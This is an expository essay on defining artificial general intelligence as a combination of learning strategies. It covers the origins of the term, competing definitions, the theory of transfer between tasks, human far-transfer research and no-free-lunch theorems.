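# Artificial general intelligence as a combination of learning strategies

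## What does it mean to define general intelligence as a combination of learning strategies?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was narrow because it could only play chess. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a large language model (a neural network that learns by predicting text) and is much more general. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts an early study in which GPT-4 solved unfamiliar problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. Researchers disagree about whether such a model is general enough to count as AGI.

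Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how good a system is with how broad its abilities are. Musser illustrates the difference in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

One definition of AGI is a system that combines many ways of learning, carries what it learns from one task to another, and so matches people across tasks that have little in common. This definition is appealing because people, the one example of general intelligence that everybody accepts, learn by copying, listening, trial and error, and working things out. But it mixes a goal with a guess about how to reach it, and the people who first used the term AGI mostly had the goal in mind.

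### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. He meant machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, that acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a person in nearly any industrial or military job, from running a mine to planning a battle. He left open how to build them, including whether to copy the brain, and he did not require them to be conscious.

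Ben Goertzel, who did the most to spread the term, had been using it for years before he learned of Gubrud's paper, as he recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in circulation, but philosophers used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", was a poor description of a system as capable as Deep Blue.

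Goertzel liked that the term "artificial general intelligence" echoed the *g* factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He was less happy with the word "general", since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. But according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on testing it in people.

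The meaning of "AGI" has since changed. According to Musser, the term began with a small group of dissident researchers and was later adopted by business leaders, many of whom now use it for something well above human level; in September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to.

### Combination, transfer and breadth

The definition by recipe contains three separate claims. Combination means the system learns in several distinct ways. Transfer means training on one task changes how well or how fast the system learns another. Breadth means it reaches human level on a range of tasks that have little in common.

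Breadth is a test of success that an examiner can apply without knowing what is inside the machine. Combination is a hypothesis about how the machine is built to achieve that success, expressed by the word "so" in the definition ("and so matches people"). A machine could have either one without the other.

Defining general intelligence as a combination of learning strategies rules out the possibility that a single method is enough, which serious researchers have proposed. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system, meaning a machine that manipulates symbols by rules, has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces this claim through the early design of AI agents. More recently, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser, considers language an "AGI-complete" task.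 Predicting the next word requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so he thinks a system that masters language gains a much broader capacity. Either proposal may be wrong, but a definition that requires a combination would reject both before anybody ran an experiment. It would also have the odd result that a machine could match people at everything and still not be AGI because it used only one learning method.

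A system can combine different methods without being generally intelligent. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's best human players at the board game Go, plays only that game. It explores possible sequences of moves and uses neural networks to estimate which are likely to win. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes it as perhaps the simplest example of a hybrid, a system in which methods of different kinds work together.

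Transfer is harder to classify. It looks like a test because researchers can measure it, yet a machine could pass a test of breadth without any transfer. For example, a system could route each of ten thousand tasks to a different specialist model, with each model trained separately and learning nothing from the others. The system could score at human level on every task, but it would have no specialist for a new task added by the examiner.

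*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) similarly argues that skill at particular tasks is poor evidence of intelligence, because designers with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can give a system as much skill as they like. Chess skill is evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. In a program, the same skill may show only that the programmers were clever.

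What a test of breadth measures depends largely on whether the examiner publishes the list of tasks beforehand. With a fixed list, a system can do well on many tasks without transferring any knowledge between them. With surprise tasks, a system that cannot reuse what it knows will struggle, so the test also partly measures transfer. The most workable reading of the definition is probably to define AGI by breadth on tasks that the designers did not prepare for, and to treat combining learning strategies as a theory of how to achieve it. That theory could well be true, but the definition should allow for it to be false.

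### The strategies to be combined

A learning strategy is a way of improving from data or experience. The main strategies are easiest to tell apart when a program uses each for the same task, such as sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

In supervised learning, the program trains on photographs that an expert has labelled, adjusting itself until its answers agree with the labels. Experts' time is expensive, and self-supervised learning avoids the need for labels. The program hides part of each photograph, guesses the missing part, and learns a good deal about mushrooms in the process. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this works on any data with exploitable internal structure, and credit it with the rise of the GPT models, which do the equivalent with text. Reinforcement learning uses a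 reward instead of labels. A foraging robot tries different actions, gains points for a good basket and loses them for a bad one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned points. Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidate programs, discard those that sort mushrooms badly, and copy the rest with random changes.

A Bayesian learner attaches a probability to each hypothesis and revises it with every observation. Suppose 10% of mushrooms are deadly, and white gills appear on 90% of the deadly ones and 30% of the others. Out of every 100 mushrooms, 36 have white gills, of which 9 are deadly and 27 are harmless. Seeing white gills therefore raises the probability that a mushroom is deadly from 10% to 9/36, or 25%.

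Symbolic inference works on explicit statements. From "every mushroom with a ring and a cup at its base is dangerous" and "this one has both", the program concludes that this one is dangerous. It can also work in reverse, finding a rule that fits all the recorded cases. Analogy needs no rule, because the program finds the stored mushroom most like the new one and classifies the new one the same way.

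Bennett thinks categories such as supervised learning, reinforcement learning and planning are of little use for thinking about AGI, because a machine that could do a scientist's work would need all of them. He instead distinguishes two more basic tools, which he calls search and approximation.

Search starts from a given structure and constructs a solution inside it. To plan a route on a map, a program can try every turn, then every pair of turns, then every triple, until some sequence ends at the destination. The answer is exact, and anyone can check it. Search is good at planning and proving theorems, and Deep Blue used it to win its match. But with three choices at each of twenty junctions, there are already 3<sup>20</sup> sequences, about 3.5 billion. A heuristic, such as a function that estimates the remaining distance, lets the program skip most of them, but search still tends to proceed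 step by step and makes poor use of parallel chips. In practice, it suits problems that people have already reduced to a few well-defined symbols.

Approximation starts with a model that turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the outputs come close to those in the data. This approach handles noise and enormous ranges of possible inputs well, and it runs efficiently on modern hardware. But its answers are only approximately right, the reasons behind them are hard to work out, and current methods need huge quantities of examples and energy. Bennett argues for hybrids largely because search and approximation have complementary strengths and weaknesses, so a hybrid can use search where a problem calls for precision and approximation where the data are messy. He also concedes that hybrids can end up ad hoc without a theory to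 guide the mixing.

Most of the strategies in the mushroom example rely on search, approximation, or both. Supervised and self-supervised learning, as engineers mostly practise them, are both forms of approximation, but they get the right answer from different sources. Evolution searches through candidate programs, and symbolic inference searches through chains of statements. Reinforcement learning usually needs both search and approximation, since the learner has to try actions and estimate their value. Bayesian learning checks every hypothesis when there are few and approximates when there are many. Analogy is a search for the nearest match under an approximate measure of similarity.

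Anyone who claims that combining learning strategies does or does not lead to AGI first has to say what counts as two strategies rather than one. Developers typically train a chatbot by self-supervised prediction, then on worked examples, then by reward. Under the textbook headings, the chatbot combines three strategies. Under Bennett's division, one could call it a single tool, approximation, used three times, although he classes OpenAI's o3, which reasons through intermediate steps before it answers, as a hybrid.

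### What current definitions count

Goldfeder and colleagues map the definitions of AGI in use along two axes. One runs from systems that can already do tasks to systems that can learn to do them. The other is which tasks matter: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do.

Chollet finds the split between doing and learning in the views of two founders of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky described AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in a person, whereas a view that goes back to John McCarthy has machines doing tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Four well-known definitions compare as follows.

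- OpenAI, in its charter, means by AGI "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is doing, and the tasks are the human ones that somebody pays for.
- Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. That is learning, over a roughly human range of tasks.
- Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with no restriction to human senses, human goals or any kind of hardware. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as doing, over anything computable.
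- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a system to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. That is mostly doing, over what such an adult's mind can do.

Some of these placements are debatable. Legg and Hutter score achievement, but across environments that nobody can fully anticipate, and *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which sets out the same definition, makes clear that an agent has to learn and adapt to do well in them. Their definition arguably belongs halfway up the axis. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is also hard to place, since one of its ten equally weighted abilities is the long-term storage of new information, which is a kind of learning.

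Definitions of AGI differ in which tasks they count. OpenAI's definition counts a plumber's manual work, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill and specialised job knowledge. They do include keeping time to a musical beat, which few employers pay for. Other definitions measure effects on the economy instead. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions thresholds of $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's 2026 principles give AGI less prominence than its 2018 charter did.

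The same system can qualify as AGI under some definitions and not others. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under DeepMind's levels of AGI, the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's approach. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Newer systems could change individual results, but the definitions would still measure different things.

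None of the four definitions on the map specifies how many ways a system must learn. Bennett argues that building AGI will take a fusion of tools, but he leaves this out of his definition. He defines AGI as a machine that can adapt at least as broadly as a working scientist.

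## When can learning one task help with an unrelated one?

To handle tasks its designers did not prepare it for, a machine must reuse something from the tasks it has already learned. Whether it can do this when the tasks have little in common depends on what "in common" means, which learning theory defines fairly precisely.

### Tasks and transfer

Learning theorists specify a task by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, a probability distribution over pairs of the two, and a loss function that assigns a number to each mistake. In the mushroom task, the inputs are photographs, the outputs are "safe" and "poisonous", and the distribution describes which mushrooms grow in a particular wood and how often each sort is poisonous. The loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The learner uses some labelled photographs to choose a rule. The rule's expected loss is its average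 loss over all the mushrooms that might grow in the wood, including ones the learner has never seen. A wood with different mushrooms gives a different task, even though the question is the same.

Transfer compares two copies of the same learner. One trains only on the target task, the task of interest. The other trains on a source task beforehand and then on the same target examples. Then:

transfer = (target loss without the source) − (target loss with the source)

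If training on the source task cuts the error on the target task from 20% to 15%, the transfer is 5 percentage points. If the error rises to 26% instead, the transfer is −6 points, which is negative transfer.

The measured benefit of a source task depends on how many target examples the learner gets. With a huge number, it could master the target task anyway, so the source task would hardly matter. Researchers therefore also measure transfer by the number of examples saved, such as needing 300 instead of 1,000 to reach an error of 10%. The two measures can give different results, because a source task may help the learner improve faster on the target task without making it better at the start.

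### The puzzle of independent tasks

Transfer between independent tasks seems impossible, because the answers to one task are no evidence about the answers to the other.

One task can provide information about another even when neither affects the other. Suppose two coins come from the same mint, which is equally likely to be one that makes only fair coins or one that makes only coins that land heads 90% of the time. No toss of one coin affects the other. Before any tosses, the chance that the second coin lands heads is 70%. But if the first coin lands heads ten times in a row, the mint is almost certainly the one that makes biased coins, and the chance for the second coin rises to nearly 90%. If we had known which mint it was from the start, tossing the first coin would have told us nothing about the second. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) makes the same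 point about learning in general: a learner that already knows the true prior (the probabilities with which its tasks arise) gains nothing by learning many of them together.

Learning one task can help with a seemingly unrelated one only if the two have something in common. They may share a representation, which is a way of describing the input that suits several tasks. Edges and textures, for example, help with recognising both mushrooms and dogs. They may share a procedure, such as changing one thing at a time to find a fault, which works on a squeaking bicycle and on a failed recipe. Or both may benefit from a better way of learning, such as checking each answer before going on.

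### Learning what to assume

Every learner needs an inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations of its data over others. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) represents this bias as a hypothesis space, the set of rules the learner can consider. The space has to be large enough to contain a good rule, but small enough that the learner can find that rule from a modest number of examples. Human experts usually choose this space, but Baxter's model describes how a learner could choose it by training on many tasks.

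The learner's environment is a probability distribution over tasks. The learner draws *n* tasks from it and *m* examples of each, then searches a given family of hypothesis spaces for one that contains a good rule for every sampled task. In Baxter's example, the tasks are "is this an A?", "is this a B?" and the same question for every other handwritten character. A space of rules that ignore small shifts and rotations of the image suits all of them.

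Baxter proves that, with enough tasks and enough examples of each, a space of rules that works well on the training tasks will probably also contain good rules for new tasks from the same environment. This is ordinary generalisation with whole tasks in place of single examples. The guarantee covers only the average, so the space may still lack a good rule for some new tasks. If the best rule for each task has a loss of 0.05 on average across the environment, as many as one new task in five could have a best loss of 0.25 or more.

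The guarantee also applies only to tasks from the same environment as the training tasks. If a learner has trained on handwriting, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover predicting stock prices. This is a serious restriction for general intelligence, because an examiner who sets surprise tasks may draw them from a distribution the learner has never sampled.

The model also doesn't remove the need for prior assumptions, because the designer still has to supply the family of spaces. There is nothing to narrow down if the only space contains every possible rule, and no space will contain good answers if they are all too narrow. Baxter thinks choosing the family is often much easier than choosing the right space, because the designer only has to assume that some useful set of features exists and provide a neural network to search for it.

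### Counting the saving

Counting unknown weights shows how far the learner can reduce the number of examples it needs. Suppose each task is to predict a number from *d* = 1,000 inputs using a weighted sum. A learner that learns one task alone has 1,000 unknown weights, so it needs about 1,000 examples if we allow one per weight.

Now suppose there are *n* = 100 tasks, and all of them depend on the same *k* = 10 features, each of which is a weighted sum of the inputs. The features have 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 weights between them, but the tasks share this cost, so it comes to 100 examples per task. Each task also needs 10 weights of its own to combine the features. The number of examples per task is therefore roughly:

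*k* + *dk*/*n* = 10 + 100 = 110

Once the learner has the features, a 101st task of the same kind needs only about 10 examples. The saving is smaller with fewer tasks or more features.

| Tasks (*n*) | Shared features (*k*) | Examples per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 550 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,100 |

The last row covers unrelated tasks. Ten features can no longer serve them all, so each task needs a feature of its own and *k* rises to 100. The count is then 1,100 and the saving has gone. (It comes out above 1,000 only because some of the weights are redundant when there are as many features as tasks.)

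This is a count rather than a theorem, and the real number of examples depends on the noise in the data, the accuracy required and the training method. Baxter proves a bound of the same form for neural networks. The number of examples needed per task grows no faster than *k* + *W*/*n*, where *W* is the number of adjustable weights in the feature map (*dk* in the count above). But *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* points out that an upper bound does not establish a saving, because a learner that took the tasks one at a time might also need fewer examples than its own bound allows. Baxter resolves this problem for yes-or-no tasks with on-off features by proving a lower bound of nearly the same form.

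The theory seems to overestimate how many tasks a learner needs. Baxter's bound on the number of training tasks grows with *W*, which would mean about 10,000 tasks in the worked example. But in an experiment Baxter reports, a network learned features with several hundred thousand weights from only 400 Japanese characters, and those features were good enough to classify about 2,600 others.

### How training on one task can do harm

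In the count, learning one task neither helps nor hurts an unrelated one. But in a neural network, it can make performance on the other worse, because the tasks may need to use the same parameters in different ways.

A network usually learns by gradient descent. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. For example, a network with a single parameter *w* might be trained on two tasks. Task A has the loss (*w* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is lowest at *w* = 1, and task B has the loss (*w* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is lowest at *w* = −1. At *w* = 0, both losses equal 1. The gradient is −2 for A and +2 for B, so a training step on A with a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 0.2. The loss on A falls to 0.64, while the loss on B rises to 1.44. If the network trains on the sum of the two losses,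 the gradients cancel and *w* stays at 0, with a loss of 1 on each task. Training on one task alone would reduce that task's loss to zero.

With many parameters, a small step on the source task changes the target loss by approximately:

−(step size) × (source gradient · target gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. The sum is positive and the target loss falls when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, while the sum is negative and the loss rises when they point in opposing directions.

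Closely related tasks can have conflicting gradients. Changing the sign of the solution to task A gives the solution to task B, but the tasks conflict because a single parameter has to fit both. Giving the network an extra input that identifies the task, or some separate parameters for each task, can remove the conflict. Unrelated tasks may well interfere less, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost at right angles. Experiments are needed to determine how often such conflicts occur in large networks.

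### Knowing which tasks to learn from

A learner could avoid negative transfer by choosing its source tasks well. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) prove that it cannot always make that choice from the data alone, even when all the tasks have the same best answer.

Two data sources can share the same best prediction rule and still differ greatly in how informative they are. Suppose the task is to predict whether chocolate has melted, and the correct rule is a single threshold temperature. A summer warehouse has many records close to the threshold, and a winter warehouse has hardly any. Summer data therefore help a great deal with winter predictions, but winter data barely help with summer predictions, where a small error in the threshold affects many bars. A symmetric measure of distance between tasks cannot represent this difference between the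 two directions of transfer.

Hanneke and Kpotufe measure how much data from a source task helps with a target task using a transfer exponent, ρ. In their setting, *N* source examples are worth roughly *N*<sup>1/ρ</sup> target examples. When ρ is 1, source data is as useful as target data. 10,000 source examples are worth about 100 target examples when ρ is 2, and about 10 when ρ is 4. A source with ρ below 1 is more useful than the target's own data, for instance because it has more cases near the decision boundary.

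Given a ranking of the sources from most to least informative, a simple procedure gets close to the best possible result, sometimes by leaving out tasks that share the right answer. Without the ranking, and with noise in the labels, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than it could get from the target's examples alone, however many sources there are. The proof constructs cases in which poor datasets look just like good ones and outnumber them so heavily that they obscure the useful evidence.

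The impossibility result depends on the noise level and the number of sources. With low label noise, pooling all the data is nearly optimal. With a single source, some procedure always adapts as well as possible, so the difficulty comes from having many sources. At a medium noise level (½ on the scale from 0 to 1 that Hanneke and Kpotufe use), the result covers only sources with one or two examples each, although in the noisiest case it covers sources of any size. It also concerns worst-case guarantees, whereas no-free-lunch theorems for single tasks average over all possible problems. Most collections of real tasks may therefore be much easier, but the result does refute the idea that adding tasks is guaranteed to help.

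### Measuring relatedness

An ideal measure of relatedness would be how much of the target a learner already has once it has the source. Mahmud and Ray proposed measuring this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The conditional version is the length of the shortest program that produces the target when given the source. A program that sorts names from A to Z needs only a few extra characters to sort them from Z to A, so the two tasks are very close. If the source does not shorten the program at all, the tasks are independent in the strict sense that rules out transfer.

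*Zeta Distribution and Transfer Learning Problem* (2018) extends the idea to a sequence of tasks, counting only the information in each task that is new given all the earlier ones. The paper's upper bound on the time needed to solve a task doubles with each additional bit of new information, so if earlier tasks reduce that information by ten bits, the bound falls about a thousandfold. The actual time may be very different from the bound.

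No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) offers a framework that includes Kolmogorov's measure and the statistical measures of Shannon and Fisher as special cases. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) adds that ease of transfer depends on the course of training as well as its endpoint. A particular learner could therefore have trouble moving from one task's solution to another's, even if the two solutions are similar.

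Practical methods mostly estimate how related two tasks are by experiment. *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels* (2020) describes two of them. Taskonomy judges a pair of tasks by how well each transfers to a third, while Task2Vec tunes a "probe" network on every task and compares the parameters. Both require training on the target tasks, which takes some of the effort that a good measure of relatedness would save.

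Scores that take less computation can mislead. In one test, *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the source and made the target tasks easier or harder by varying the number of classes. Two established scores, H-score and LogME, tended to be higher when transfer was worse. A much simpler method, which labels each image according to its nearest neighbours, tracked the change in difficulty.

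### How far learning transfers in people

Schools used to defend subjects such as Latin partly by arguing that they trained the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this kind of claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* by measuring people's skill at one task, training them on a similar task, and then measuring the first skill again.

In the experiment that Thorndike and Woodworth describe most fully, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes, then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after each guess, until they had improved. By the end, their average errors were between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres on the rectangles, but still between 5 and 21 on triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size. Four people had improved on these other shapes, and two had got worse. In another experiment, a man who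 practised on lines of up to 1.5 inches cut his error to 22% of its starting level, but his total error on 28 lines of 6 to 12 inches rose from 7.5 inches to 11.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one activity probably helps with another only where the two have "identical elements". The most successful of the six people fits this explanation. This person's error on the other shapes fell to about a fifth of its former level, which Thorndike and Woodworth attributed to a habit of correcting for a constant bias in the guesses. This correction worked for any shape.

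The evidence is thin by modern standards. The experiments had very few subjects, and Thorndike and Woodworth called them rough. In a related study of people marking words on a page, eight people with no training took 86% to 95% as long on the second test as on the first, so some of the apparent transfer may have come from familiarity with the test.

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related activities, from far transfer, between activities that share little visible content. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that "far" covers too many things. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions. Three concern what transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance that researchers measure, and the demands on memory. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social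 setting, and the mode, such as writing or speech. When a student uses a statistics lesson at work a year later, the transfer is far in time and physical setting but near on other dimensions. Barnett and Ceci find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions and think it is misguided to look for a single effect size for far transfer.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, draw on an analysis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants, to estimate the effect of programmes that use memory exercises, video games, music, chess or active video games to raise general mental ability. The programmes improved performance on tasks similar to those practised (near transfer). The average gain on unrelated tasks (far transfer) was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. This gain disappeared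 when Gobet and Sala corrected for publication bias and included only studies with an active control group, whose members do some other activity and so have similar reasons to expect improvement. The estimate fell from 0.19 to −0.02 for music, from 0.12 to 0.00 for working memory training in adults, and from 0.13 to 0.01 for chess, although only three chess samples had an active control group.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) had earlier reported the same pattern. Chess masters and expert musicians are more intelligent than average, but the paper found that the apparent benefits of chess, music and memory training shrink as the quality of the experiments rises. We would expect both findings if intelligent people are more likely to take up chess and music and persist with them.

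Gobet and Sala answer Barnett and Ceci's objection by testing it. If different kinds of training had different effects, the results should vary by more than chance, and for far transfer they do not. This is a good answer for short training programmes, though not every review is as negative. *Training Willpower* counts 16 meta-analyses of training in attention, memory and self-control, of which ten found significant near transfer and four found significant far transfer. Weak control groups can still produce a significant average, so Gobet and Sala's corrected figure is the better guide.

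People can do a wide range of tasks, but these results suggest that intensive practice at one does almost nothing for the rest. Any definition of AGI that treats transfer as the route to human breadth therefore probably overstates the role of far transfer between particular skills. It also probably understates how much people learn separately, building on shared abilities such as language.

### Schooling and analogy

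The strongest evidence for broader effects comes from schools. In the 1950s and 1960s, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study that used this reform to compare the IQ scores of over 100,000 men, who were tested when they entered military service. Each extra year of school added 3.7 IQ points on average.

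*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* cites a meta-analysis of such natural experiments, covering 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people, that estimated the gain at roughly 1 to 5 IQ points per year of education. According to *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability*, the gain was 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. The same paper describes the last figure as doubtful because it comes from a weak research design.

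Schooling can raise IQ scores without far transfer, because many IQ tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. They found that schooling had a standardised effect of about 0.15 on working memory and on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, as well as on acquired knowledge. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that pupils may learn better strategies and test-taking skills, or that years of using memory and reasoning at school may strengthen those abilities. If most of the gain comes from test-taking skills, it is nearer transfer than it appears to be.

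Baxter's model suggests one reason school might succeed where brain training fails. A memory game is one task, or a few very similar ones, and the worked count shows no reduction in the examples needed when there are few tasks. School involves hundreds of different tasks over many years. This is only an analogy between a theorem about machines and data about children, but it fits both sets of results.

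Research on analogy suggests instead that people often have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. In a well-known example from Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. The same idea solves a medical problem, destroying a tumour with several weak rays that meet at one point, but a reader of the first story can easily miss the connection. *Promotion of knowledge transfer and retention in year 2 medical students* calls this the problem of "inert knowledge", and *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, reports that students often do not realise that a concept they have learned applies in a new context. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, holds that transfer requires both the ability to reason about relationships between examples and the knowledge of when to do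 it.

A failed test of transfer may therefore mean that the two tasks share nothing useful, or that the learner overlooked what they share. A hint can help tell these apart, because it can only work if the learner already has the relevant knowledge.

The test may also come too early to show a benefit. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged that they had measured only how well people performed on the second activity, and that training might help people improve faster afterwards even if it didn't change their initial performance. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes school administrators who wanted this kind of benefit from education, so that students could keep learning for themselves after they left.

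## Can any learner, human or machine, be good at everything?

Baxter's guarantee covers new tasks only if they come from the same environment as the training tasks. A learner without that restriction would be good at everything. The usual reason for thinking no such learner can exist is the no-free-lunch theorems, which critics of general intelligence often cite.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the no free lunch theorem for supervised learning in 1996. He proved that every learner has the same average error on cases outside the training data when every possible way of labelling the data is given equal weight. That average equals the error of random guessing.

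Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, show this with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features. The same argument works for mushrooms. Suppose we classify them by whether they have a ring, white gills and a cup at the base, which makes eight kinds. A learner has seen six kinds, all safe, and has to guess whether the other two are safe. There are four ways to label those two as safe or unsafe, and all four fit what the learner has seen.

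| True labels of the two unseen kinds | Guess: safe, safe | Guess: safe, poisonous | Guess: poisonous, poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 2 right | 1 right | 0 right |
| Safe, poisonous | 1 right | 2 right | 1 right |
| Poisonous, safe | 1 right | 0 right | 1 right |
| Poisonous, poisonous | 0 right | 1 right | 2 right |
| Average | 1 right | 1 right | 1 right |

The remaining guess, poisonous then safe, also averages one right out of two. The labels of the first six kinds don't change this average, because the same four possibilities remain whatever those labels are.

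With more than two classes, guessing is wrong more often, and so is every learner when averaged over all labellings. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the average error for *c* classes as (*c* − 1)/*c*. Any program that reads the ten handwritten digits would therefore get 90% of new images wrong on average.

The theorem also applies to methods for choosing between learners. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back some of the data, tests several learners on it and keeps the best, while in anti-cross-validation the researcher keeps the worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that the two methods do equally well on average over all labellings, although he can't imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation.

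### What the theorem assumes

Giving every labelling equal weight means assuming that past observations don't help predict future ones. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, if every sequence of sky colours is equally likely, then after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is just as likely to be green as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that equal weighting in effect assumes that learning is impossible. Unsurprisingly, all learners are equally good under that assumption.

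Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement that needs no assumption about how likely each labelling is. Any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. So no learner is best everywhere, and every learner needs an inductive bias. This leaves open whether the situations in which a given learner fails ever occur.

Wolpert doesn't claim that all problems are equally likely in the real world either. He uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, and puts more emphasis on a formula for expected performance, which multiplies the learner's performance on each problem by the probability of that problem and adds up the results. Suppose there are two kinds of problem, smooth and jagged. Learner A gets 90% on smooth problems and 30% on jagged ones, while learner B gets 60% on both. They tie if the two kinds are equally common. If 80% of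 problems are smooth, A averages 78% and B still gets 60%. If only 20% are smooth, A averages 42%.

Performance therefore depends on how well the learner fits the problems it meets. Wolpert adds that we can't choose a learner just by showing that the world isn't uniform, since some non-uniform worlds favour A and others favour B. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has given no reason to average over possible worlds. They also think that many standard methods avoid the problem, because these methods take a set of assumptions as input alongside the data and only have to do as well as possible given those assumptions.

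### A universal learner on paper

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general bias, a preference for whatever a short computer program can produce. His method, Solomonoff induction, uses every program that could have produced the observations so far. It weights a program of *n* bits by 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight, and predicts by weighted vote.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the preference for simple rules with a question from an intelligence test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? The obvious rule, 2*k*, gives 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it gives 58. If the simple rule took 20 bits to write and the complicated one took 30, the simple rule would have 1,024 times the weight, so 58 would get less than 0.1% of their combined weight.

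Solomonoff induction makes a limited number of wrong predictions on any deterministic sequence that a program can generate. The total is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply because Solomonoff induction gives programs unequal weights. Wolpert accepts such results and regards them as consistent with his theorem because they assume a preference for simplicity.

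The guarantee is for a learner that finds out the right answer after every guess. For a learner that has to train first and answer later, Lattimore and Hutter prove that it can beat chance under Solomonoff's weighting, but they describe this result as "extremely weak". They also show how much depends on the choice of training data. For example, the task might be to label all sixteen strings of four bits, where the correct label is the first bit. If the training data are the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always answer 0", so even a learner with an ideal preference for simplicity would get all eight of the others wrong. A random selection of strings would very probably have led to the right rule.

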